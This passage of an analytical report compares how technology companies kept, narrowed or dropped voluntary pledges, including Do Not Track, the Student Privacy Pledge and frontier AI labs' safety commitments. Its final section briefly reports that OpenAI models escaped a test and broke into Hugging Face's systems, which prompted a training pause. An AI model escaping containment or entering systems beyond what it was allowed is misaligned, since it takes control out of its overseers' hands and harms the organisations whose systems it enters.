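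The advertisers' objection to turning Do Not Track on by default was reasonable, because a website cannot learn what a particular person wants from a signal that every browser sends automatically. But users had not chosen to be tracked either. Honouring Do Not Track would lose advertisers little money while few people used it, and their promise depended on use staying low. Microsoft also had less revenue at risk than Google, which relied far more on advertising. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015.

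The Alliance quit the working group in September 2013. W3C said it would continue "with renewed momentum", but Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, was among those who expressed doubts, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014 and Twitter in 2017.

W3C closed the group on January 17, 2019. In the closing notice, Jia (2019) explained that "adoption has not proceeded". Days later W3C published the group's compliance rules, Doty, West and colleagues' *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), as a non-binding document. The advertisers' promise counts as dropped.

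The promise probably delayed legislation. While the talks continued, legislators who disliked regulating the internet could say that the industry was already solving the problem. The bills of 2011 never passed, and neither did the broader privacy law that the White House proposed on the day of the advertisers' announcement. But this evidence is circumstantial, because Congress has also repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law for other reasons.

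### The same signal with a law behind it

In 2020 a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy researchers introduced Global Privacy Control. It works almost exactly like Do Not Track, with the browser adding a line to each request. The main difference is that the signal has legal force in California. Residents there have the right to stop a business selling their personal information, and state regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to do so, rather than letting advertisers decide what it means.

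In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle California's first public case over the signal. The state's attorney general alleged that Sephora had let other companies track its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services, had not told customers it was selling their data, and had ignored their signals. The exchange counted as a sale under the same broad definition that later worried Mozilla's lawyers. The penalty was small for a company of Sephora's size, but the settlement also required it to honour the signal and report to the state on its compliance.

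California has kept enforcing its privacy act, as *Attorney General Bonta Secures $1.4 Million Settlement with Mobile App Gaming Company* (California Attorney General, 2025) shows. It has also largely settled whether browsers should send an opt-out signal by default. From January 1, 2027, browsers must offer Californians a setting that sends the signal, but users will have to switch it on.

Global Privacy Control covers less than privacy groups wanted from Do Not Track, because a website may still record what visitors do on its own pages. Do Not Track probably delayed a federal privacy law, but it left behind a working design and a clear idea of what had gone wrong, which later helped in enforcing a state law.

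### The Student Privacy Pledge

In 2014, American parents' protests over school data brought down inBloom, a service that aimed to store up to 400 pieces of information about each pupil. California passed a strict law on pupils' data that September. A month later the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, and the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, launched the Student Privacy Pledge. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism*, 13 companies and one nonprofit signed at first, and the trade body held that privacy rules could be modernised without new legislation.

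Signatories of the Student Privacy Pledge made twelve commitments, including not to sell pupils' information, not to use their browsing behaviour to target advertisements, and to maintain reasonable security. eSchool News' *More and more ed-tech companies have signed on* (2015) reported that President Obama endorsed the Pledge in January 2015 and that it had 108 signatories by February. The number eventually reached 498. The organisers said in Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Signatories* that the commitments were meant to "concisely detail existing federal law", so some of them added little to what the law already required.

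The organisers described the Pledge as legally enforceable, because the FTC or a state could sue a signatory for deception if it broke the Pledge. The Future of Privacy Forum also read each applicant's privacy policy and terms of service before admitting it. The Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements* reports that nearly every applicant changed its policies or practices to qualify.

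However, reading a company's policy does not show what its software does. In *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge*, Ferrari (2021) wrote for EFF that the organisers apparently had no system for regularly checking compliance. He also found loopholes in the updated pledge. For example, it exempted "de-identified" data without defining the term, so a company might argue that replacing a pupil's name with a number was enough.

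EFF had already asked the FTC to enforce the Pledge against Google, a signatory, complaining that Google was collecting data about pupils who used its general services while logged in to their school accounts. The trade body answered that the Pledge covered only services designed and marketed for schools. EFF wrote that the FTC had not acted on the complaint by the Pledge's second anniversary, in October 2016.

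### Evidence on compliance

Two studies give quite different impressions of the Pledge. In *Peeling Back the Student Privacy Pledge*, Pfeffer-Gillett (2018) read the policies and terms of a sample of signatories and concluded that noncompliance might be "a significant and prevalent issue". In *2022 K12 Edtech Safety Benchmark Findings Report 2*, LeVasseur and Doern (2023) reported on 1,357 apps that American schools required or recommended. Their organisation, Internet Safety Labs, tested the apps and recorded where each one sent data. The organisation rated an app "Do Not Use" if, for instance, the app carried any advertising or sent data to Facebook or Amazon.

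| Apps in the study | Rated "Do Not Use" | Any advertising | Advertising based on activity elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered by the Student Privacy Pledge | 38.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Certified by 1EdTech, an education technology group | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified by children's privacy programmes that the FTC approves | 73.8% | 21.6% | 0% |
| All apps | 54.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |

Apps covered by the Pledge did much better than average, but the Pledge may not have been the reason, since careful companies were probably more likely to sign. About 28% of the apps in the sample were made for neither education nor children, so the Pledge did not cover them. The figures also leave out the apps that school districts use to send news to families, which were among the least safe in the study and included some from signatories. Even so, few of the remaining Pledge apps carried advertising,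 though all that did appeared to use the kind the Pledge prohibited.

In August 2022, the organisers of the Student Privacy Pledge removed a signatory, Illuminate Education, for the first time. They had preferred to bring companies back into compliance, because a company that left the list would no longer be promising anything about its future conduct. Illuminate stored pupils' grades, disabilities and disciplinary incidents, and hackers had used a former employee's login to steal records in a breach that affected more than 10 million pupils. The company would not say whether it had encrypted all the data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022), and the organisers referred the case to the FTC and two states. THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) noted that nobody had previously tested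 whether the FTC would enforce the Pledge.

The FTC took more than three years to bring its case. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc*, it accused the company of misrepresenting its security. The FTC based this charge on the company's privacy policy and its contracts with schools, and did not mention the Pledge. The settlement requires Illuminate to improve its security and delete data it doesn't need. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the FTC made the order final in June 2026.

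California, New York and Connecticut obtained $5.1 million from Illuminate in November 2025. The California Attorney General's complaint, *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc*, cited the Pledge as one of the company's public statements about security. But the state also sued under its laws on pupils' data and medical records, which applied whether or not Illuminate had signed it, so the Pledge seems to have added some evidence to a case the state could have brought anyway.

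### Retirement

The organisers retired the Pledge on April 25, 2025, shortly after removing a second company, PowerSchool, over another large data breach. By then, more than 40 states had passed laws on pupils' data, many of them stricter than the Pledge and binding on companies that had never signed it. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded in *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) that the Pledge had "served its purpose". In *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025), John Verdi, the group's senior vice president for policy, said the Pledge was not designed for the problems that AI raises.

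The Pledge counts as lapsed. Signatories are still bound by it for data they collected while on the list, but the organisers planned to keep the list public only until the end of July 2025. Parents who want to hold a company to the Pledge may now struggle to prove that the company signed it.

The Pledge did not noticeably delay state laws. By 2020 states had passed about 130 of them, and at least 19 states had adopted some version of California's law, which was older than the Pledge. The Pledge may have made these laws easier for companies to accept, since signatories had already adopted similar rules. Its effect on Congress is less clear, where a bill introduced three months before the Pledge never became law.

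### Speed and expertise

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that companies can agree on rules faster than legislators can. The Student Privacy Pledge took effect nationwide less than three months after its launch, whereas it took about a decade for 40 states to pass student privacy laws. In the meantime, the pledge gave pupils in states without such laws some protection.

Companies also know their own technology better than legislators do. The engineers who build browsers can tell whether a signal will work, and a law that specifies technical details may soon be out of date. In a letter to Education Week, the Pledge's organisers wrote that schools "must be able to unleash the full potential of data-driven technologies" (Schneiderman and Polonetsky, 2015, *Pledge Reflects Ed-Tech Leaders' Concern for Student-Data Privacy*), which a badly written law could prevent. The argument from expertise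 is even stronger for GNI, because no single country's law can determine how a company should respond to the police in every other country.

Do Not Track undermines both arguments. Its working group failed in more than seven years to get the industry to adopt the signal, while California brought its case against Sephora less than two years after Global Privacy Control launched. The advertising companies had plenty of expertise, but they also had the most to lose from a strict definition of tracking. The joint promise did not remove competitive pressure either. An advertising network that ignored the signal could sell better-targeted advertisements than one that honoured it, and nobody could force it to comply.

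Laws on pupils' data have not worked perfectly either. LeVasseur and Doern found that states without a law like California's were 85% more likely to have school apps with advertising based on pupils' activity elsewhere. But they also found such apps in 13 states with such a law, and suspected they would find them in nearly all the others with a larger sample.

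## What the surviving pledges have in common

Including the three industry codes, this report compares 27 technology pledges. By the end of 2026, companies had kept nine, narrowed seven and dropped eight, and three had lapsed. No single feature explains why the nine lasted. Six required little sacrifice, and in three of those six cases the company had also given up much of its power to break the pledge.

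In the table, "high cost" means the company had to give up a lot of income, a large market or an edge over competitors to keep its pledge. "Growth" includes large bills and investors who want a return. The period for WhatsApp's promises starts with its sale in 2014.

| Pledge | Year | Form | Who outside could enforce it | Cost | Main pressure | Outcome | Years until first narrowed or dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
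| Craigslist: no outside advertising | Undated | Owners' policy | Nobody | High | Growth | Kept | – |
| Wikipedia: no advertising | 2002 | Statement | Nobody | High | Growth | Kept | – |
| Global Network Initiative: principles and assessments | 2008 | Joint code | Its board | Low | Government | Kept | – |
| Google: no censored search in mainland China | 2010 | Statement | Nobody | High | Government | Kept | – |
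| Twitter: employees' patents only for defence | 2012 | Contract | Inventors | Low | Change of control | Kept, as far as is known | – |
| Apple: phones it cannot unlock | 2014 | Built into the product | FTC | Low | Government | Kept | – |
| WhatsApp: private messages | 2014 | Built into the product | FTC | Low | Change of control | Kept | – |
| Kickstarter: charter commitments | 2015 | Charter clause | Nobody; shareholders could sue | Low | Little | Kept | – |
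| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police | 2020 | Statement | Nobody | Low | Little | Kept | – |
| Mozilla: never sell personal data | Undated | Statement | FTC | High | Growth | Narrowed | Unknown |
| Google: no payment for search listings | 2004 | Statement | Nobody | High | Growth | Narrowed | 8 |
| Apple: privacy of data on its servers | 2014 | Statement | FTC | High | Government | Narrowed | 3.4 |
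| WhatsApp: no advertising | 2014 | Statement | Nobody | High | Change of control | Narrowed | 11.3 |
| DeepMind: patient records kept apart from Google | About 2016 | Statement | Hospitals | Low | Growth | Narrowed | About 2 |
| Amazon: no facial recognition for police | 2020 | Statement | Nobody | Low | Growth | Narrowed | 2 |
| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition | 2020 | Statement | Nobody | Low | Growth | Narrowed | 3 |
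| Google: no banner advertisements in search | 2005 | Statement | Nobody | High | Growth | Dropped | 8 |
| Advertisers: honour Do Not Track | 2012 | Joint code | Nobody | High | Competition | Dropped | 0 |
| Etsy: B Lab's standards | 2012 | Certificate | B Lab | High | Growth | Dropped | 5 |
| DeepMind: no military use | 2014 | Terms of sale | Nobody | High | Change of control | Dropped | 10 at most |
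| WhatsApp: no data for Facebook's advertising | 2014 | Statement | FTC | High | Change of control | Dropped | 2.5 |
| Elastic: Apache code stays Apache | 2018 | Statement | Nobody | High | Competition | Dropped | 3 |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | 2018 | Statement | Nobody | High | Government | Dropped | 6.7 |
| Redis: always BSD | 2018 | Statement | Nobody | High | Competition | Dropped | 5.6 |
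| Oracle: MySQL under the GPL for five years | 2009 | Declaration to a regulator | European Commission | Low | Competition | Lapsed | – |
| Ello: no advertising or sale of data | 2014 | Charter clause | Nobody; shareholders could sue | High | Growth | Lapsed | – |
| Student Privacy Pledge | 2014 | Joint code | FTC and states | Low | Little | Lapsed | – |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Elastic's promise counts as dropped because the company broke it for its main products, while Google's promise about search listings counts as narrowed because it still covers ordinary web results. "Don't be evil" is not in the table because there is no clear way to test whether it was kept. Outsiders cannot check whether DeepMind has kept its 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and Facebook never said that its 2021 shutdown of facial recognition was permanent.

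| | Kept | Narrowed | Dropped | Lapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **By form** | | | | |
| Statement or policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Contract, certificate or declaration to a regulator | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Charter clause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Built into the product | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **By main pressure** | | | | |
| Growth | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
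| Change of control | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Competition | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Little | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All seven narrowed pledges were plain statements or policies, which a company can reinterpret without asking anyone. No pledge survived when competition was the main pressure. Government pressure did less damage than one might expect, although Google's refusal to censor in China nearly failed. Half of the 14 broken or narrowed pledges with known dates lasted three and a half years or less.

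These counts prove very little. Even if the 27 pledges were a random sample, nine survivors would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The sample is not random, because Google and DeepMind made six of the pledges and broken promises attract more attention. For example, Accountable Tech's *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate's first AI Insight Forum* (2023) gave senators a history of technology companies' promises that listed only broken ones.

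### Five explanations

In 11 cases, an outsider could enforce the pledge, at least in theory. Companies kept four of those 11 pledges and five of the other 16, almost the same proportion, but they dropped only two of the 11 outright, compared with six of the 16. WhatsApp's promise about data is the worst fit for the idea that outside enforcement helps pledges last. WhatsApp changed its policy 689 days after the sale closed (Douglas, 2025, *M&A Exceptionalism in Privacy Law*), despite a warning letter from the FTC, and the FTC never brought a privacy case over the change. An enforcer that only sends letters seems to make little difference. The best evidence that an enforcer can make a difference by acting is California's enforcement of Global Privacy Control.

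Low cost better explains which pledges survived. Companies dropped none of the 11 cheap pledges and half of the 16 expensive ones. If they had dropped eight of the 27 at random, all eight would have been expensive only about once in 170 tries. But anyone who rates a pledge's cost afterwards already knows whether the company kept it, and may call it expensive because the company dropped it. Craigslist fits the explanation worst, since its owners turned down advertising money for decades. IBM and Amazon also fit poorly, because they narrowed promises that cost them almost nothing.

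Precise wording makes a broken promise easier to spot, but it doesn't seem to prevent one. Redis used the word "always" in its pledge and still changed its licence. Precise wording can even help a company find a loophole, as "general purpose" did for IBM. Users also cannot assume that a founder's clear public words match the legal text. Jan Koum's blog posts sounded much firmer than WhatsApp's privacy policy at the time of the sale. Douglas quotes the policy as saying the app was "currently ad-free and we hope to keep it that way forever". It added that the company would update that section if it ever introduced advertising.

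Control by the original founders does not reliably explain why pledges survive. Google is the strongest counterexample, because it first retreated from its pledges while Larry Page and Sergey Brin still had the voting power they had offered as a safeguard. Craigslist shows that determined founders can protect a pledge. But hired executives made the promises that Apple and Microsoft kept, and WhatsApp's encryption remained after both founders left. A pledge's survival depends on whether the people in control want to keep it, which can change even while the founders are in charge.

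The last explanation is that companies keep promises to people who can leave. The cases of Wikipedia's Spanish editors and the Google employees who helped end Project Maven support it. Elastic is the hardest case to explain this way, because it changed its licence even though users could take the whole program elsewhere. Their departure may have helped bring the program back to open source later, so the ability to leave may be more useful for reversing a broken promise than for preventing one.

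None of the five explanations covers all nine surviving pledges. Apple and WhatsApp built their products so that they could not read certain data, and Twitter gave its inventors contractual power over their patents. Breaking those promises would take new software or a legal fight, whereas Elastic and Redis broke theirs just by publishing a new licence. Kickstarter, Microsoft and the members of the Global Network Initiative gave up little by keeping theirs. The other three pledges were expensive to keep. The owners of Wikipedia and Craigslist did not want the money they were giving up, and Google kept its position on Chinese censorship partly because someone leaked its plan to abandon it.

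### Promises in larger samples

Researchers avoid some of the selection problem by studying every company that made the same kind of promise. One example is Responsible Care, which American chemical companies created in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and their trade association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

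*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the effect of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. It compared each facility's reported toxic releases, weighted by how dangerous the chemicals were, with the releases expected from a facility of that size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members.

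In the simpler statistical models, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than nonmembers. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that joining did not help. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and without a comparison group, the association could easily have credited Responsible Care with the decline.

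King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's programme with the nuclear industry's scheme for policing its own safety, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down. They suggest that a joint pledge may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The failure of Do Not Track is consistent with that suggestion, which is an inference from one industry. By 2002 the chemical companies had replaced their codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme.

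Pledges also attracted different kinds of companies in different industries. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more, while the Student Privacy Pledge probably attracted companies that were already careful about privacy. A signature alone therefore does not show which kind of company signed.

Climate targets offer a larger test because hundreds of companies chose the same deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) identified 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions ended in 2020. The targets had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

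| Outcome by 2021 | Firms | Share | Firms whose outcome the press covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| No longer reported | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

The failure rate looks too low because some firms stopped reporting on their targets. Of those that had promised a fixed cut in total emissions, 63% would have missed it, according to their own figures. If the same were true of all 320 firms that stopped reporting, about 28% of the whole sample would have failed. The pandemic does little to explain why they stopped, since only 15% of them did so in 2020.

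Companies that missed a target faced almost no visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading, no increase in environmental proposals from shareholders, and no general decline in media sentiment or environmental ratings. Yet the companies' ratings and media coverage had improved when they announced the targets. Three failures reached the press, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell by about 4% and 6% relative to what the market would predict. Two share prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that press coverage may hurt companies that admit failure more than those that say nothing.

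As in the emissions study, some technology companies dropped or narrowed their pledges quietly. Google did not mention its old promise when it started charging merchants, and Amazon described its moratorium more narrowly without announcing a change. But companies met 61% of the climate targets and kept only a third of the technology pledges. Part of the gap must exist because well-known failures attract attention. The pledges also differ in how long they last, since a company can finish meeting a 2020 target but can still break a promise never to show advertisements decades after making it.

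The study complicates two of the five explanations. More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, although energy and materials firms, which often find cuts hardest, had the lowest success rates. Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met fewer targets, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that where scrutiny is stricter, dropping a target from view may do a company less harm than missing it. If so, an enforcer has to check for promises that have disappeared as well as those companies report breaking.

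Animal-welfare campaigners keep public lists of which companies have kept their promises. By February 2026, they had counted as fulfilled 64% of the cage-free egg promises due before that year, but only 6% of promises under the Better Chicken Commitment, according to Polanco (2026), in *Tactics In Practice*. That commitment asks for slower-growing breeds and more space for chickens raised for meat. The most likely reason for the difference is that these changes cost more than switching to cage-free eggs, which suggests that public monitoring works best when a promise is fairly cheap to keep.

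### What leaders protect when they sell

More than thirty American states have passed laws letting directors consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, by Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, examines the terms of 105 sales of public companies to private-equity firms between 2000 and 2019 in 18 of those states. In 95% of the sales, corporate leaders negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to dismiss staff. The few promises they obtained were vague, and the intended beneficiaries could not enforce them. Shareholders received large premiums over the earlier share price, and executives often secured payments or continued employment for themselves.

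WhatsApp's sale followed this pattern closely. Its founders negotiated protection for their own shares but made their promises to users only in a blog post. DeepMind's leaders are an exception because they asked Google for a ban on military use and reportedly got one, though it did not last.

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its leaders obtained a 38% premium for shareholders but did not seek even an informal assurance about the company's stated values, according to Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under The Bus*. Experts quoted by Hinks (2023) in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale ‘overstated’* thought this conclusion went too far, because other interests will always come second while the law favours shareholders. That is a fair objection to relying on Twitter alone, but it is less convincing against the 105 earlier sales, where the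 law let directors weigh other interests and they made almost no use of that freedom. Twitter's patent promise apparently survived the same sale, probably because the company had put it in contracts with its inventors ten years earlier, so nobody had to bargain for it in the sale.

Douglas studied what happened to the privacy promises of 15 companies that large technology firms bought between 2006 and 2023. She compared each company's policy before the sale with the first new version afterwards. Ten policies changed moderately or significantly, nine of them within nine months. Facebook added advertising uses to the policies of WhatsApp, Instagram and the data company Onavo. But Apple removed permissions for outside firms to monitor users of the music app Shazam, and LinkedIn's policy became clearer in some ways and more intrusive in others after Microsoft bought it.

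Fourteen of the 15 original policies already let the company change the terms on its own. Instagram's policy did not mention a possible sale of the business until a day before Facebook completed the purchase. Douglas chose deals that seemed likely to harm privacy, and she studied the text of the policies rather than the companies' conduct. She also did not compare these companies with similar ones that stayed independent, whose policies may have changed just as often. Her results support the narrower point that the buyer matters, since Facebook depended on advertising and added it, while Apple had less use for the data.

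### Revision or retreat

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a pledge. Demis Hassabis could be right that some fixed bans age badly, and some of the climate targets that vanished had given way to more ambitious ones. Treating every change as a betrayal would also teach companies to promise nothing, or to promise only what is vague. Four questions help to separate a responsible revision from a retreat:

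- Has something important changed that the company could not reasonably have foreseen when it made the promise?
- Does the new version give up only as much as that change requires?
- Does the company announce it in advance, quote the old promise and explain the reason?
- Do people who relied on the promise keep its protection for what they have already handed over?

Changing a pledge without a new fact to justify it is a retreat, even if the company does so openly. Changing it much more than the new fact requires is also a retreat. A company handles a justified change badly if it hides the change or applies it to people who trusted the old terms.

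Redis fails the first question, because it already had its grievance when it made its promise. Mozilla fails the second, because a narrower promise would have solved its legal problem. Russia's invasion of Ukraine might have justified Google allowing work on air defences, but it does not explain why Google also removed its ban on surveillance that violated international norms.

Apple's withdrawal of stronger encryption in Britain comes closest to a responsible revision. Apple announced the change, limited it to Britain and let existing users keep the feature for the time being, though the law stopped it from fully explaining why. The airline Finnair was less open, even though its later goals may have been tougher. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2020 Finnair's financial statements did not mention its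 target for that year and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045.

Protecting people who relied on the old terms is practical. Douglas found that the privacy policies of Giphy, an image service, and One Medical, a healthcare company, kept the old rules for information already collected and applied new ones only to later data. WhatsApp could have done the same in 2016.

The hardest part of the test is deciding what a company could have foreseen, because its managers know the most about that and have a stake in the answer. A company can reduce this problem by stating in the original pledge what would justify a change and who will decide whether it has happened. Microsoft named a condition but left itself to decide when Congress had met it. Oracle's pledge had a five-year term, so nobody had to make that judgment.

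## How frontier AI labs' safety commitments compare with this record

Like Microsoft's promise on facial recognition, the frontier AI labs' main safety commitments depend on a condition that each company judges for itself. The labs promise to add stronger safeguards if their tests show that a new model has a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done much of what they promised, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, which was to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Unlike most of the older pledges, some of the labs' promises now have legal force.

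### What the labs have promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it rewrote the policy. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had a framework, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The labs have also made joint promises, each time at a government's urging. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, including all three labs, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to let outsiders test their models and to publicly report what the models can do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised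 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

Six companies, again including the three labs, signed a one-page accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord asks each lab to put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The signatories already followed several of its recommendations (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so signing required little change from them.

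DeepMind has less formal protection than Anthropic or OpenAI because it belongs to Google and no longer has its own ethics board. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose duties the public cannot enforce, and each has added another safeguard.

A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's operating company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. This requirement is stricter than directors' ordinary duty to balance interests, and it gives the two attorneys general grounds to object.

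Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). But Fortune reported from the company's share filing that a single share, held through a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. As at Google, this arrangement protects the company's commitments from public shareholders but not from the founders.

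### What the public evidence shows

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company passed a test only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest at 13%.

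The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three passed only two of the three tests. The eleven may still have protected their weights, because the companies had not promised to publish how they did it. A detailed description of their defences might help someone steal the weights.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise on the one commitment to publish information, which covered seven of the 30 tests. OpenAI failed two of those seven, on reporting its models' limitations and the uses they suit. Some scores were too generous, because companies that made no images or audio automatically passed most of the tests on labelling AI-generated content, a promise that did not apply to them. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgments, largely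 because the promises were vague.

Google's lapse was clearer. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests, and it published a short one about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, though the public could already use it. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Publishing the report promptly would have required little of Google, so this resembles the way IBM and Amazon narrowed promises about facial recognition that had required little of them.

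In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had run one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. These changes were small and Anthropic recorded them publicly, but each made its safety policy easier to meet.

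### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached a more dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 does not contain that commitment.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that some of the safeguards future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for instance, judged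 its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

Competition was the most important reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast, the same image On the Media had used for Apple's encryption.

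Anthropic's old safety promise was weaker than it sounded. The first version let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. The second, from October 2024, let it loosen them whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund found this exception in a footnote and wrote that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding.

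Anthropic handled the change responsibly in some respects. It explained the change at length, kept its existing safeguards, and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also published a list of safety goals that it called nonbinding. But it announced the change on the day it took effect, and competition was foreseeable, since the policy had included an exception for it. The commitment counts as dropped, after lasting two years and five months.

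Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that many outsiders considered the rewrite a broken commitment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They gave Anthropic a C+ for safety overall, the highest mark, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C.

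### What the labs have given up

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept two others under much greater pressure. Its contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give up these limits, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its sales to every company with defence contracts. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, though in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

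Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence so far that a frontier lab will keep an expensive promise. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms two months later. The refusal did bring Anthropic favourable publicity, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Its two limits were also narrow, because it would do most other kinds of military work. Even so, its leaders could not have known how severely the government would respond.

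OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That summer, its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Basu notes a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

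Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. It said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, since a delay can shrink one company's lead without slowing the field much.

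Neither lab had promised these particular pauses, so the pauses show what the labs' current leaders are willing to do, but not whether a pledge would hold under different leaders or closer competition.

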